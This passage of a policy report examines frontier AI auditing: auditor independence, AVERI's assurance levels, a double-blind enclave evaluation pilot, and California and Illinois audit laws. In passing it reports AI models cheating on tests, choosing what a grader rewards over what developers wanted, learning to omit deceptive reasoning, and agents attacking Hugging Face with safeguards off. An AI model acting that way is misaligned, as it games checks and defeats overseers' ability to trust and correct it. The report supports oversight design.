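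Changing who pays also leaves the problem of access. METR takes no fees from developers, but it still has to stay on good terms with them to see unreleased models. In the model, V would then be the value of future access rather than future fees, and a common fund would not reduce it. The Gujarat reform addressed both fees and access, because a plant could not choose its auditor or refuse the one assigned to it without breaking the rules. An AI fund would need the same power to send in an assessor the developer did not want.

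### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The pollution trial in Gujarat had hundreds of plants and more than 30 audit firms. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people to assess the developers' models. Losing one client would cut the work of a Gujarat audit team with 15 plants by about 7%, compared with a third for an AI assessor with three clients.

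Random assignment is also less effective in a small market. If only two organisations can test a model's knowledge of biology, each will examine the same developer about half the time, and the testers may hope to work for that developer. Changing assessors often would also waste knowledge, because it takes months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial audits. These could also suit AI, as long as the developer couldn't end an assignment early.

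A bigger difference is that AI safety has no settled measure. Engineers who sample the same pipe with the same equipment should get similar results, which they can compare with a legal limit, but two honest AI evaluators may get very different results because one found better instructions for the model. From the same tests of one model, METR obtained time horizons of 11 hours and more than 270 hours, depending only on how METR treated the model's cheating.

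This makes re-checks less useful as a deterrent. They discourage lying only to the extent that a liar is more likely to be penalised than an honest auditor. Suppose someone re-checks 20% of reports. In pollution work, a re-check might contradict 90% of false reports and 5% of honest ones, so lying raises the chance of a penalty by 17 percentage points (0.2 × 0.85). In AI, where honest experts often disagree, the figures might be 60% and 40%, so lying raises it by only 4 points (0.2 × 0.20).

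With a $500,000 penalty, those differences are worth $85,000 for pollution and $20,000 for AI. Only the pollution figure exceeds the $70,000 gain from leniency in the original example. If random assignment cuts the gain to $10,000, both exceed it. So who chooses the auditor matters more when the measure of safety is vaguer. A bonus for agreeing with the re-check would also be risky in AI, because assessors might copy the usual view instead of reporting an unusual finding.

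Some parts of an AI audit are still easy to re-check. A second examiner can check whether the tests ran on the strongest version of the model, whether the machines were offline, or whether a survey's published summary matches the answers. A funder could pay auditors for accuracy on these points without tying their pay to the overall judgement of risk.

Mistakes in AI audits may also take longer to come to light. The Gujarat re-checks took days, and Germany's boilers exploded often enough to show which practices were dangerous. Bond defaults may take years, which is one reason Becker and Milbourn give for why agencies' reputations respond slowly to bad ratings. A catastrophe caused by AI might come later still, or happen only once. An auditor who values money a year from now 10% less than money today would treat a $500,000 penalty in ten years as a loss of about $174,000 today. By then, the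 person who signed the report may have left the profession. An overseer could penalise careless work, such as a skipped test or an unread record, before anyone is harmed.

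## The AVERI proposal for graded audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, contains the most detailed design for a frontier AI audit, including an overseer that can penalise careless auditors. Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, launched a non-profit called the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) at the same time, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

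The AVERI proposal is for developers whose models are at most a year behind the best on broad tests of ability. It mainly concerns models with private weights, since outsiders can already download the others.

### Why the audit covers the whole company

The audit would address four kinds of risk:

- misuse, such as cyberattacks and fraud;
- unintended behaviour, from an agent that deletes important files to a system that escapes human control;
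- poor information security, such as the theft of model weights;
- harm that arises from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that did not involve frontier AI or had done little harm. This comparison is useful, but it can't show whether the list covers dangers that have not yet occurred. The list deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

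An auditor's conclusion about one product may be correct but not hold for the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen. The auditor may examine a company's best-known model while the company uses a riskier one internally. The tested version may behave differently from the one customers get, because adding a tool or loosening a filter can change behaviour even if the model stays the same. Parts that seem safe separately may be dangerous together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that takes many steps. Finally, a company may protect its public service well but leave its model weights exposed, and a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

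Six months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test with some safeguards switched off. The attack illustrates the first error, because an audit of OpenAI's public products would not have examined the setup that caused the harm.

Auditors would therefore look at three parts of a company. They would examine its models, along with the filters and security systems around them. They would check its computing hardware, because a large undisclosed training run would still use a lot of chips. They would also study how the company makes safety decisions: who can approve a release, how staff respond to incidents, and whether people cut corners under pressure. Brundage argued again for auditing organisations instead of single models that April, in a Lawfare interview for *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

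### The four assurance levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) indicates how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Length | Access | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
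| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' internals, logs, safety documents, staff | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models including weights, any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

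Brundage and colleagues made these estimates in January 2026 and call the costs very uncertain. Their dates for the top two levels are based on the assumption that large investments begin soon.

At **AAL-1**, the auditor sends prompts to several versions of a system, with its filters on and off, and reads the answers and the model's written reasoning. It also reads some documents and interviews a few key staff. This could reveal that a model writes working attack code, or that a company's documents plainly contradict its policy. But the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. It would probably miss an ability that only skilled prompting brings out, a rule that staff ignore in practice, or a model that nobody mentioned.

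A typical conclusion would be that, in three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Such a finding goes out of date quickly, and readers can learn little from it about the rest of the company.

At **AAL-2**, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, examines models with all their safeguards removed, and checks that the underlying models are the same ones customers use. It also asks staff in several departments how decisions happen in practice. This work can expose negligence and selective reporting of good results. The auditor still assumes that its samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving it.

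An AAL-2 audit is much better at finding carelessness than fraud. Suppose a company has 200 release records, and staff skipped a required test in 10 of those releases. An auditor who reads 20 records at random has about a 66% chance of seeing at least one of the 10, but no chance if managers hide those 10 before the auditor draws the sample.

At **AAL-3**, hiding records becomes harder because auditors stay for years, watch major decisions as the company makes them, and may examine anything. They also account for the company's computing power. For example, a company with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days of computing over 90 days. If auditors can match only 8.1 million of those to its records, the missing 900,000 would be enough to run 30,000 chips for 30 days. The auditors would know how large a secret training run could have been, though not what the chips had done, and could demand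 an explanation.

Someone other than the company must pay for an AAL-3 audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted report. The auditors still have to trust that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. A company that tampered with the equipment might fool them.

**AAL-4**, the highest level, is for readers who expect the company to cheat whenever it can. Chips would supply cryptographic proof of the software they run, and auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, and employees could earn a reward for reporting hidden computers. Auditors should then be able to detect even fairly small secret training runs, though not a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

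Brundage and colleagues take this standard of proof from arms control. They think governments may need it to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

The AVERI proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These developers might be defined as companies that, within the past year, produced a system less than three months behind the best at the time. The proposal does not say who should move to the top two levels, or when. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible as of January 2026.

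### Where METR's work at Anthropic fits

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR later embedded evaluators inside Anthropic, with most of the access that AAL-2 requires. They can use internal systems and talk to staff, which helps them find out whether Anthropic follows its own policies.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic meets one condition of AAL-3, because donors pay for METR's work. But AAL-3 also requires full access to every model and the authority to examine any process, and Anthropic withholds some information, including model architecture. AAL-3 further requires several auditors and an oversight body that reads their unredacted reports, whereas METR works alone and without such a body.

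By the paper's criteria, METR has AAL-2 access, but to complete an AAL-2 audit it would also have to repeat a sample of Anthropic's tests, confirm that it had examined the models actually in use, and compare the company's decisions with its rules. AAL-2 also requires an accredited auditor, and the paper proposes an accreditation scheme because frontier AI auditing had none. Readers will have to judge from METR's reports whether its work reaches AAL-2.

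### Quality, people, demand and technology

Brundage and colleagues warn that if audit rules are a rigid checklist, companies will satisfy the list and neglect risks it omits, while vague rules let a company shop around for a lenient auditor. Standards also often take years to update, while AI can change within months.

The AVERI proposal would set stable goals while letting auditors change their methods, under an overseer modelled on the PCAOB, which supervises American financial auditors. Like the PCAOB, the overseer could accredit and fine auditors, and its standards would need government approval. Several governments could have the power to appoint and remove board members, many of whom should come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

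The overseer could inspect an audit by having a second team repeat it with the same access. Brundage and colleagues also suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. The overseer would then know which questions honest auditors often disagree on, and could avoid punishing an auditor for a single failed re-check on those questions.

Finding enough auditors may be harder than paying them. If each AAL-3 audit cost $5 million a year, auditing five developers would cost $25 million a year. But few people understand all of the areas involved, which include frontier models, security, company governance and specialist fields such as biology. The paper therefore proposes a lead auditor that hires specialists and takes responsibility for the result. Auditors would earn a basic accreditation in AI, audit methods and ethics, then add endorsements in subjects such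 as biosecurity. Academics and graduate students could join audits part-time.

The small number of frontier developers also makes strict independence difficult. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A firm whose clients all pay the same fees needs at least seven to keep each below 15%. Brundage and colleagues therefore think AI may need a higher limit, unless audit firms also do other work.

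Share ownership poses a similar problem because many experts hold shares in AI companies. The proposal would bar only lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, while other team members would disclose theirs. This is a reasonable compromise when a shareholder does a narrow technical task, but that specialist may be the only person on the team who can judge a crucial piece of evidence.

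Auditors may also turn down the riskiest companies for fear of being sued, for instance if an unfavourable report lowers a company's share price. Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, but warn against making it so broad that nobody is liable when something goes wrong.

Demand for audits is uncertain while they remain voluntary. The Decoder reports hopes that business customers and insurers will insist on them even if governments do not. The paper expresses less confidence in this because some developers do not sell to businesses or release products at all. It suggests that governments begin by requiring audits for the AI they buy, especially for health and defence, and consider a general requirement for developers above some threshold.

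The top two levels also need technology that does not yet exist at the necessary scale. An employee can switch off a safety feature in moments or carry model weights out on a USB stick, and it is very hard to prove that nobody has. Auditors have to see enough to be sure without learning secrets they might leak. Zero-knowledge proofs could help, since they let a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, but they still take too much computing power for wide use. Brundage and colleagues want companies to start AAL-3 pilots anyway, using simpler methods such as careful vetting of auditors.

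### Filling in the details

In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage accepts that the paper provides "only a vision" and that actual standards need much more detail. He describes AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, as an early "bronze standard". AVERI helped to found the forum, and some AVERI staff helped to write AEF-1.

AEF-1 mostly concerns the relationship between an evaluator and a developer. Evaluators disclose who they are, what they examined, how the developer limited their access or publication, and any conflicts of interest. They choose their own methods, and their pay must not depend on the result. A reader would learn from the disclosures if a developer had a veto over a report, for example, but AEF-1 does not specify what a developer must do to be safe.

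A separate proposal, Audit Cards, lists six kinds of information that a published audit report should include: the auditors' identity, the scope, the methods, the access and other resources the auditors had, the steps taken to protect the integrity of the process, and any review of the results. It overlaps heavily with AEF-1, which suggests that agreement on disclosure may come sooner than agreement on acceptable risk. Disclosure is also easy to check, since a reader only has to see whether the information is there.

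Manheim, Martin and colleagues welcome the growing interest in AI audits but see many challenges. They argue for audit standards boards, permanent bodies that would keep methods and standards up to date as the technology changes. These boards would be similar to the overseer in the AVERI proposal. The argument also applies to AEF-1, because a good standard from 2026 could become an obstacle by 2028 if nobody is responsible for revising it.

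Apollo Research has worked out one part of the access problem in more detail. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo wants outsiders to assess the later stages of a model's training, at three tiers of access. In the first, evaluators test checkpoints. In the second, they also examine the training data, the rewards and the model's attempts at tasks. In the third, they review how the developer responded to warning signs, including every change it made partway through training.

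The third tier matters because reasonable corrections can add up to a bad result. For example, a developer might see a model reasoning about deception and respond by training it on better-looking reasoning. After enough rounds, the model may have learned to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning. Each round would look sensible to an auditor who saw only that round, and the finished model would also look fine.

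Apollo's experiments with an OpenAI model show how much a model's behaviour can change during training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint chose 87% of the time what the grader would reward over what the developer wanted, compared with 40% for an earlier checkpoint. Assessments during training can run alongside it, so they need not delay a release. That removes one of the developers' main reasons for resisting outside tests, although the assessments need some of the developers' most valuable data.

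### Is there anything to audit against?

Frontier AI does not yet have an agreed standard to audit against, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. They note that existing rules generally require a developer to have a safety policy but specify little about what it must contain. Until better standards exist, they propose that auditors use the company's own policy, the law, industry practice and criteria that experts write for newer risks.

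With this approach, a company could get a good report by promising very little. When xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying, an auditor could have called it a breach only because xAI had published a numerical limit. The paper mentions others' proposed solution, in which governments set the maximum acceptable risk and private organisations find efficient ways to stay below it.

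That would not answer Ajeya Cotra's objection that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify. Auditors can start with simpler facts, such as whether staff ran a promised test. But without an agreed limit on risk, a verdict that a company is safe enough is mainly the auditor's opinion.

### What a certificate proves

The other main objection is that a certificate may reassure people more than the evidence justifies. Financial auditors already face this problem, because the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, which is much more than auditors promise.

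In response, Brundage and colleagues would require each report to state its assurance level, what the auditor left out and why, and any reservations. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. The auditor would draw a negative conclusion if a company refused access without a good reason. A certificate would lapse or drop a level after an important change to the model, its safeguards or the way people use it. Experts have not agreed how large a change should count.

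These rules would help careful readers, such as an insurer's specialists. Most customers will see only that a company has had an independent audit, and won't know that at AAL-1 the auditor relied largely on what the company told it. Brundage and colleagues admit some other professions would not call such a limited check an audit. They use the word anyway because they consider a limited check better than none. Reserving it for AAL-2 and above would have reduced the risk of misunderstanding.

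Under the proposal, companies can fix problems before publication, which makes them safer sooner and gives managers a reason to cooperate. But this has a similar drawback, because the public may read that a company has good safeguards and never learn that they were poor a month earlier. Auditors could avoid this by listing the serious problems they found along with the repairs.

Governments could make false reassurance worse by rewarding it. Some people have suggested limiting the legal liability of developers that pass an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit would leave nearly everyone else worse off.

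### AVERI's money and its first pilot

AVERI raised $7.5 million, according to The Decoder. Brundage lists the donors:

- the organisations Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Good Forever Foundation and Sympatico Ventures;
- the AI Underwriting Company, which publishes the AIUC-1 standard;
- the individuals Geoff Ralston and Craig Falls;
- several former employees and current non-executive staff of frontier AI companies.

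No donor provides a majority of AVERI's money. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, but accepts free use of the developers' models. METR's stricter rule also excludes donations from developers' ordinary employees. Those employees may want more scrutiny of their employers, as Brundage believes, but many probably own shares that a harsh audit could make less valuable. The AI Underwriting Company has a different commercial interest, since its business grows if companies want more audits and certificates.

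AVERI describes itself as a think tank and does not plan to become a large audit firm, but it runs pilots to show that new kinds of audit are possible. In August 2026 it announced one with Google DeepMind that dealt with a common problem in testing. When an evaluator sends questions to a company's model, the company can see them and could train on them. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but developers are very reluctant to hand over their weights.

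Google DeepMind (2026) calls its solution a "double-blind" evaluation. As MINT Research describes it, the two sides used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The test had four main steps:

1. AVERI and Google agreed on the code that the enclave would run. Google could hide secret parts of its code if those parts used only approved functions that could not send data out.
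2. The hardware confirmed that the enclave would run the agreed code.
3. Google's model weights and AVERI's questions entered the enclave in encrypted form.
4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that AVERI used unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation with its own questions. The pilot was a large step forward from OpenMined's 2024 demonstration, which used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and only five rows of test data.

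The blindness was incomplete. AVERI knowingly allowed some of Google's code in without a full inspection because the code was too difficult to adapt. Google's services also helped verify the enclave, so AVERI had to trust Google to some extent. That trust would be acceptable at AAL-1 or AAL-2, where the auditor assumes the company is not actively deceiving it, but not at AAL-4.

Encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost. The time people spent on legal agreements and code review cost more, so the method could become much cheaper if later audits can reuse those agreements.

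The pilot demonstrated a tool for auditors but did not examine how Google makes safety decisions. AVERI took no payment. It gave Google a confidential report and published no score for the model, so the public would not have learned of a bad result. Brundage suggested funding future audits by pooling money from the industry, or by letting companies pay for an audit but not choose the auditor. The second idea resembles the system Gujarat now uses for its factories.

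The technical team next aims to run the method on groups of connected chips. The pilot used a single chip, which was enough for Flash-Lite but would not be enough for the largest models, where secret test questions about weapons or hacking matter most.

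## Audit and verification laws in California and Illinois

Developers can refuse the audits AVERI proposes unless a law requires them. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers. In September, California passed two laws about the people who do such work, but the state doesn't require any developer to hire them. California's approach resembles an older proposal to let licensed private firms do part of a regulator's job.

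### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield first made the proposal in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A longer version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), describes two problems with regulating AI. Legislatures struggle to turn a goal into technical rules, and they work more slowly than AI companies. But if industry bodies write the rules instead, private companies decide how much harm is acceptable, and Hadfield and Clark argue that elected governments should make that decision.

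In a regulatory market, the government sets only the outcome, which could be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The private regulator works out the detailed requirements, monitors the company and can fine it, while the government audits the regulator.

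Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will draw money and talent into new ways of regulating. A private regulator of banks, for example, might build software that continuously samples a bank's transactions and checks how well its AI systems perform.

Fathom, an American non-profit, promotes a similar plan, in which the government would license independent verification organisations (IVOs). Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, describes two main differences. Developers would choose whether to take part, and those that did would get partial protection from lawsuits. IVOs could not fine developers, so their only serious sanction would be to refuse a certificate, which would lose the IVO income.

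The legal protection gives developers a reason to volunteer for an audit, but not to want a thorough one. If a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $50 million and a certificate would cut that by 40%, the certificate is worth $20 million whether the IVO spends a year on the work or a week. The protection therefore improves safety only if someone other than the developers ensures that IVOs are strict.

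### What makes a private regulator vigilant

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study which payments would keep private regulators strict. Its model has a population of private regulators, whose incentives are set by a government, and a population of AI companies. Each regulator first decides whether to pay for good staff and tools. The companies see this choice and then decide whether to develop AI safely or cut corners. Strategies with higher payoffs spread through each population as its members copy one another.

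A made-up example shows the companies' problem. Two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and working safely costs 1. A company that cuts corners finishes 1.5 times as fast, which raises the prize to 150 per unit of time, but it has a 40% chance of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Its expected prize is therefore 90. If a regulator catches a company cutting corners, assume that the company drops out of the race. These are one company's expected payoffs:

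| Regulator | Company's choice | Rival is safe | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax, catches nobody | Safe | 49 | −1 |
| Lax, catches nobody | Cuts corners | 90 | 45 |
| Vigilant, catches 60% | Safe | 49 | 59 |
| Vigilant, catches 60% | Cuts corners | 36 | 29 |

With a lax regulator, each company earns more by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, even though both would earn more if both were safe (49 each instead of 45). With a vigilant one, each earns more by being safe, again whatever its rival does. With these numbers, a regulator has to catch about 46% of offenders to have this effect. A regulator that catches 30% costs money but doesn't change what the companies do.

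The regulators need a reason to be vigilant too. In the model, a vigilant regulator loses 1 unit per company before any government payment, while a lax one breaks even. Suppose the government has 2 units to spend per company and can choose between three rules:

- **Flat payment.** Every regulator gets 2. The vigilant one keeps 1 and the lax one keeps 2, so regulators become lax.
- **Bounty.** A regulator gets 2 only when it catches a company cutting corners. If companies respond to a vigilant regulator by behaving safely, it catches nobody and loses 1. Regulators then do better by becoming lax, and companies start cutting corners again.
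- **Vigilant incentive.** A regulator gets 2 unless the government finds that it missed something it should have caught. A vigilant regulator with safe clients keeps 1. A lax one with unsafe clients gets nothing.

Bova and colleagues recommend the vigilant incentive, which requires a government that can discover what the regulators missed. If the government discovered only half of the lax regulator's failures in this example, that regulator would also average 1 and have no reason to improve. Larger payments would help, but Bova and colleagues warn that generous incentives can slow down harmless products.

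The main danger in the older audit industries is that a company can reject a strict auditor and hire a more lenient one. The model leaves this out because it assigns each company a regulator. It also assumes that the government can force companies to accept oversight. Its results are useful for deciding how to pay regulators, but they don't show that a market where companies choose their own regulators would work.

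### California approves verifiers

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of SB 813, and the bill began close to Fathom's plan. Legislators removed much of the original bill over successive drafts, which are summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). At first, the state's attorney general would have chosen private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that failed. If a certified model later injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise.

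A later draft dropped this presumption and gave the work to a new standards commission. The California Assembly analysed a version under which auditors could assess a system against an "advanced safety standard". Legislators then cut the commission and gave what remained to the existing Government Operations Agency.

The governor signed the final bill on 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as IVOs and when they lose that status. Any company, non-profit, university or individual can apply. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they propose. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and are free from the developer's control. An IVO may charge the developer market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result.

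The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary, and the law explicitly does not require any developer to hire an IVO. A developer whose audit follows a standard identified under the law gains only a piece of evidence, which is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case if someone sues over harm caused by AI. The injured person's lawyers can still argue that the audit was superficial, which would be hard to do if a certificate settled the matter. The audit's limited legal weight makes a lenient audit less valuable, but it also gives developers less reason to pay for a good one.

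California's second law, AB 1405, covers auditors whether or not they are IVOs. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors disclose their services, qualifications and the standards they use, and the public can report misconduct. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the problem.

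Registration is not proof of competence, since auditors do not have to pass an exam or hold a certificate. But AB 1405 has stricter independence rules than SB 813:

- An auditor may not examine work that it designed or carried out for the client.
- An auditor may not have a financial or business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count.
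- Nobody may join an audit who had important responsibilities for its subject at the client during the previous 12 months.
- People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the client while it is under way.

An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The final law lets them begin negotiating one as soon as the audit ends. Dropping the 12-month bar is a significant loss because people in this field often move between evaluators and developers. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead of the law's.

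The rules could affect some existing evaluators. If Accenture did a covered audit of Anthropic, for example, the state would have to decide whether Accenture's business helping clients adopt Claude impairs its independence. Apollo might have trouble auditing a system trained with a method it had helped OpenAI develop. Neither problem would arise in ordinary research or testing, because AB 1405 applies only to audits of compliance with state law.

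The cost of the register could also drive small non-profits away. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version. If 50 auditors split that cost equally, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year. But the register covers more than frontier AI, so many more auditors may share the cost, and the final law sets only a maximum for the fees.

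### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois' SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, had support from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House. The governor signed it on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York already had laws on frontier AI, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither requires independent audits. Legislators dropped audit clauses from earlier bills in those two states.

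The Illinois audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later.

From the same date, each of these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Such risks could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. They include expert-level help with a weapon, a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, and a model that escapes its developer's control. The framework must explain how the developer sets its capability thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased model weights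 and manages the risks of using models internally.

The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these duties and assesses its internal controls. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to be competent, to have access to experts in frontier model safety and to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but may not make the fee depend on the result.

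Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require them to read these materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The act does not expressly give auditors a right to interview staff. It protects safety employees who report a danger or violation to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not mention reports to the auditor. An engineer might therefore want legal advice before telling the auditor about a skipped test, especially after the disputed dismissals at OpenAI.

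The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It makes the redactions itself, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security, and has to describe and justify them as far as it safely can. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency are also entitled only to a redacted version. Under the AVERI proposal, an overseer would read the full reports from the deeper audits.

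A bad audit does not automatically lead to a penalty. Suppose a developer's framework promises a biological weapons test before any internal use of a new model, and the auditor finds that staff skipped it for two models. If the deviations are material, the auditor must describe them, explain why they happened and recommend any improvements. The attorney general could then sue the developer for breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

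If a court counted the skipped tests as a first and a second violation, the developer would owe at most $4 million. That is 0.8% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. The audit rules do not let the auditor or the state stop a release, but the audit could give the attorney general evidence that would otherwise stay inside the company. California's attorney general had no such audit report to use when suing OpenAI in November, because California's frontier law does not require one.

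The law creates paid work for auditors, but perhaps not much. If ten developers each bought an audit for $300,000 to $600,000, the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for their lightest level, the market would be worth $3 million to $6 million a year. Some of this work may start early, since Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins.

| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
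|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner | An auditor approved by the state as an IVO | Any registered auditor | Any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer |
| Must a developer hire one? | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Standard | Existing standards identified by the agency, plus the IVO's own methods | Recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist | The act and the developer's own framework |
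| Who pays? | The developer may | The developer may | The developer |
| Access | No right of access | No right of access, but the report must list gaps | All materials reasonably necessary |
| Publication | The IVO reports yearly to the state on its methods and funding | The report goes to the client | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report |
| After a bad finding | No penalty | No penalty for the developer | A civil penalty if the state proves a violation |
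| Main date | Rules for IVOs due by 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Audits from 1 January 2028 |

Each state has adopted part of a regulatory market. California will approve independent verification organizations (IVOs), but developers don't have to hire one. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor, though it has no system for approving auditors. A developer could use an IVO approved by California for its Illinois audit, but California's rules for IVOs may not be ready until the day the Illinois requirement takes effect, so the first auditors may have no approval from either state.

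Neither state sets a required outcome, which Hadfield and Clark consider the government's main job. They mention a Chinese standard for generative AI that requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. The standard shows how a government can set a measurable target and let companies decide how to meet it, though it is not a template for American safety law, because the underlying Chinese rules also require AI services to follow "core socialist values".

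### Would competing verifiers be strict?

Scholl argues that a market of verifiers will favour speed and low cost over safety. A developer will choose the IVO that approves its product with the least trouble, as banks took their securities to the most lenient credit-rating agency. The threat of losing a licence years later will do little to deter a verifier that would lose clients now by being strict. He notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined only $745,000.

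Scholl argues that AI customers have less reason to insist on strict verification than the buyer of a building has to want it to meet the fire code. Some of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people other than the customers. Some customers may prefer a developer with a lenient IVO, because it can spend more time on features they want.

His argument was aimed at schemes like California's, but it applies more strongly to the Illinois law. A Californian developer gains so little from an IVO's approval that it may not bother to look for a lenient IVO. In Illinois every large developer has to buy an audit, and many will presumably want a cheap one with few criticisms. The ban on fees that depend on the result does not prevent a developer from hiring a different auditor the next year. The act also sets no penalty for a careless auditor and does not provide for anyone to repeat part of the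 work. The lead auditor has to sign the report, which puts their reputation at risk, but outsiders will see only the redacted version.

In Gujarat, auditors could not compete for clients but could still earn more by being accurate. Scholl's objection to assigning verifiers at random, that it would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better methods, is therefore too strong. Illinois could likewise pay auditors more for accuracy. It already charges large frontier developers a share of the cost of administering the act, and it could raise that fee to cover the audits and choose the auditors itself. The vigilant incentive in Bova and colleagues' model would work in much the same way, as long as the state could discover what auditors had missed.

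Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, makes a different case for IVOs. As Scholl summarises it, governments would make the political decision about what standard AI has to meet, and independent experts would establish whether a system meets it, which would "insulate the facts" from political pressure. Scholl replies that the evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics, and that Freedman offers no way to keep AI testing from being politicised too.

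Freedman's division of labour between establishing the facts and making the political choice is sensible, but neither California nor Illinois has followed it, because neither has said how much risk is acceptable. In California, applicants to become IVOs propose their own measures of risk, with guidance from an agency that has to consult engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. In Illinois, the developer sets its own thresholds and decides what to promise, though an auditor can establish fairly objectively whether staff ran a promised test.

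Scholl's vaccine example shows that people can politicise a sound finding, but it doesn't show that independent findings are useless. A public audit report would at least make it harder for a company or an official to misstate the facts, though heavier redactions would reduce this benefit.

### Federal law and the other states

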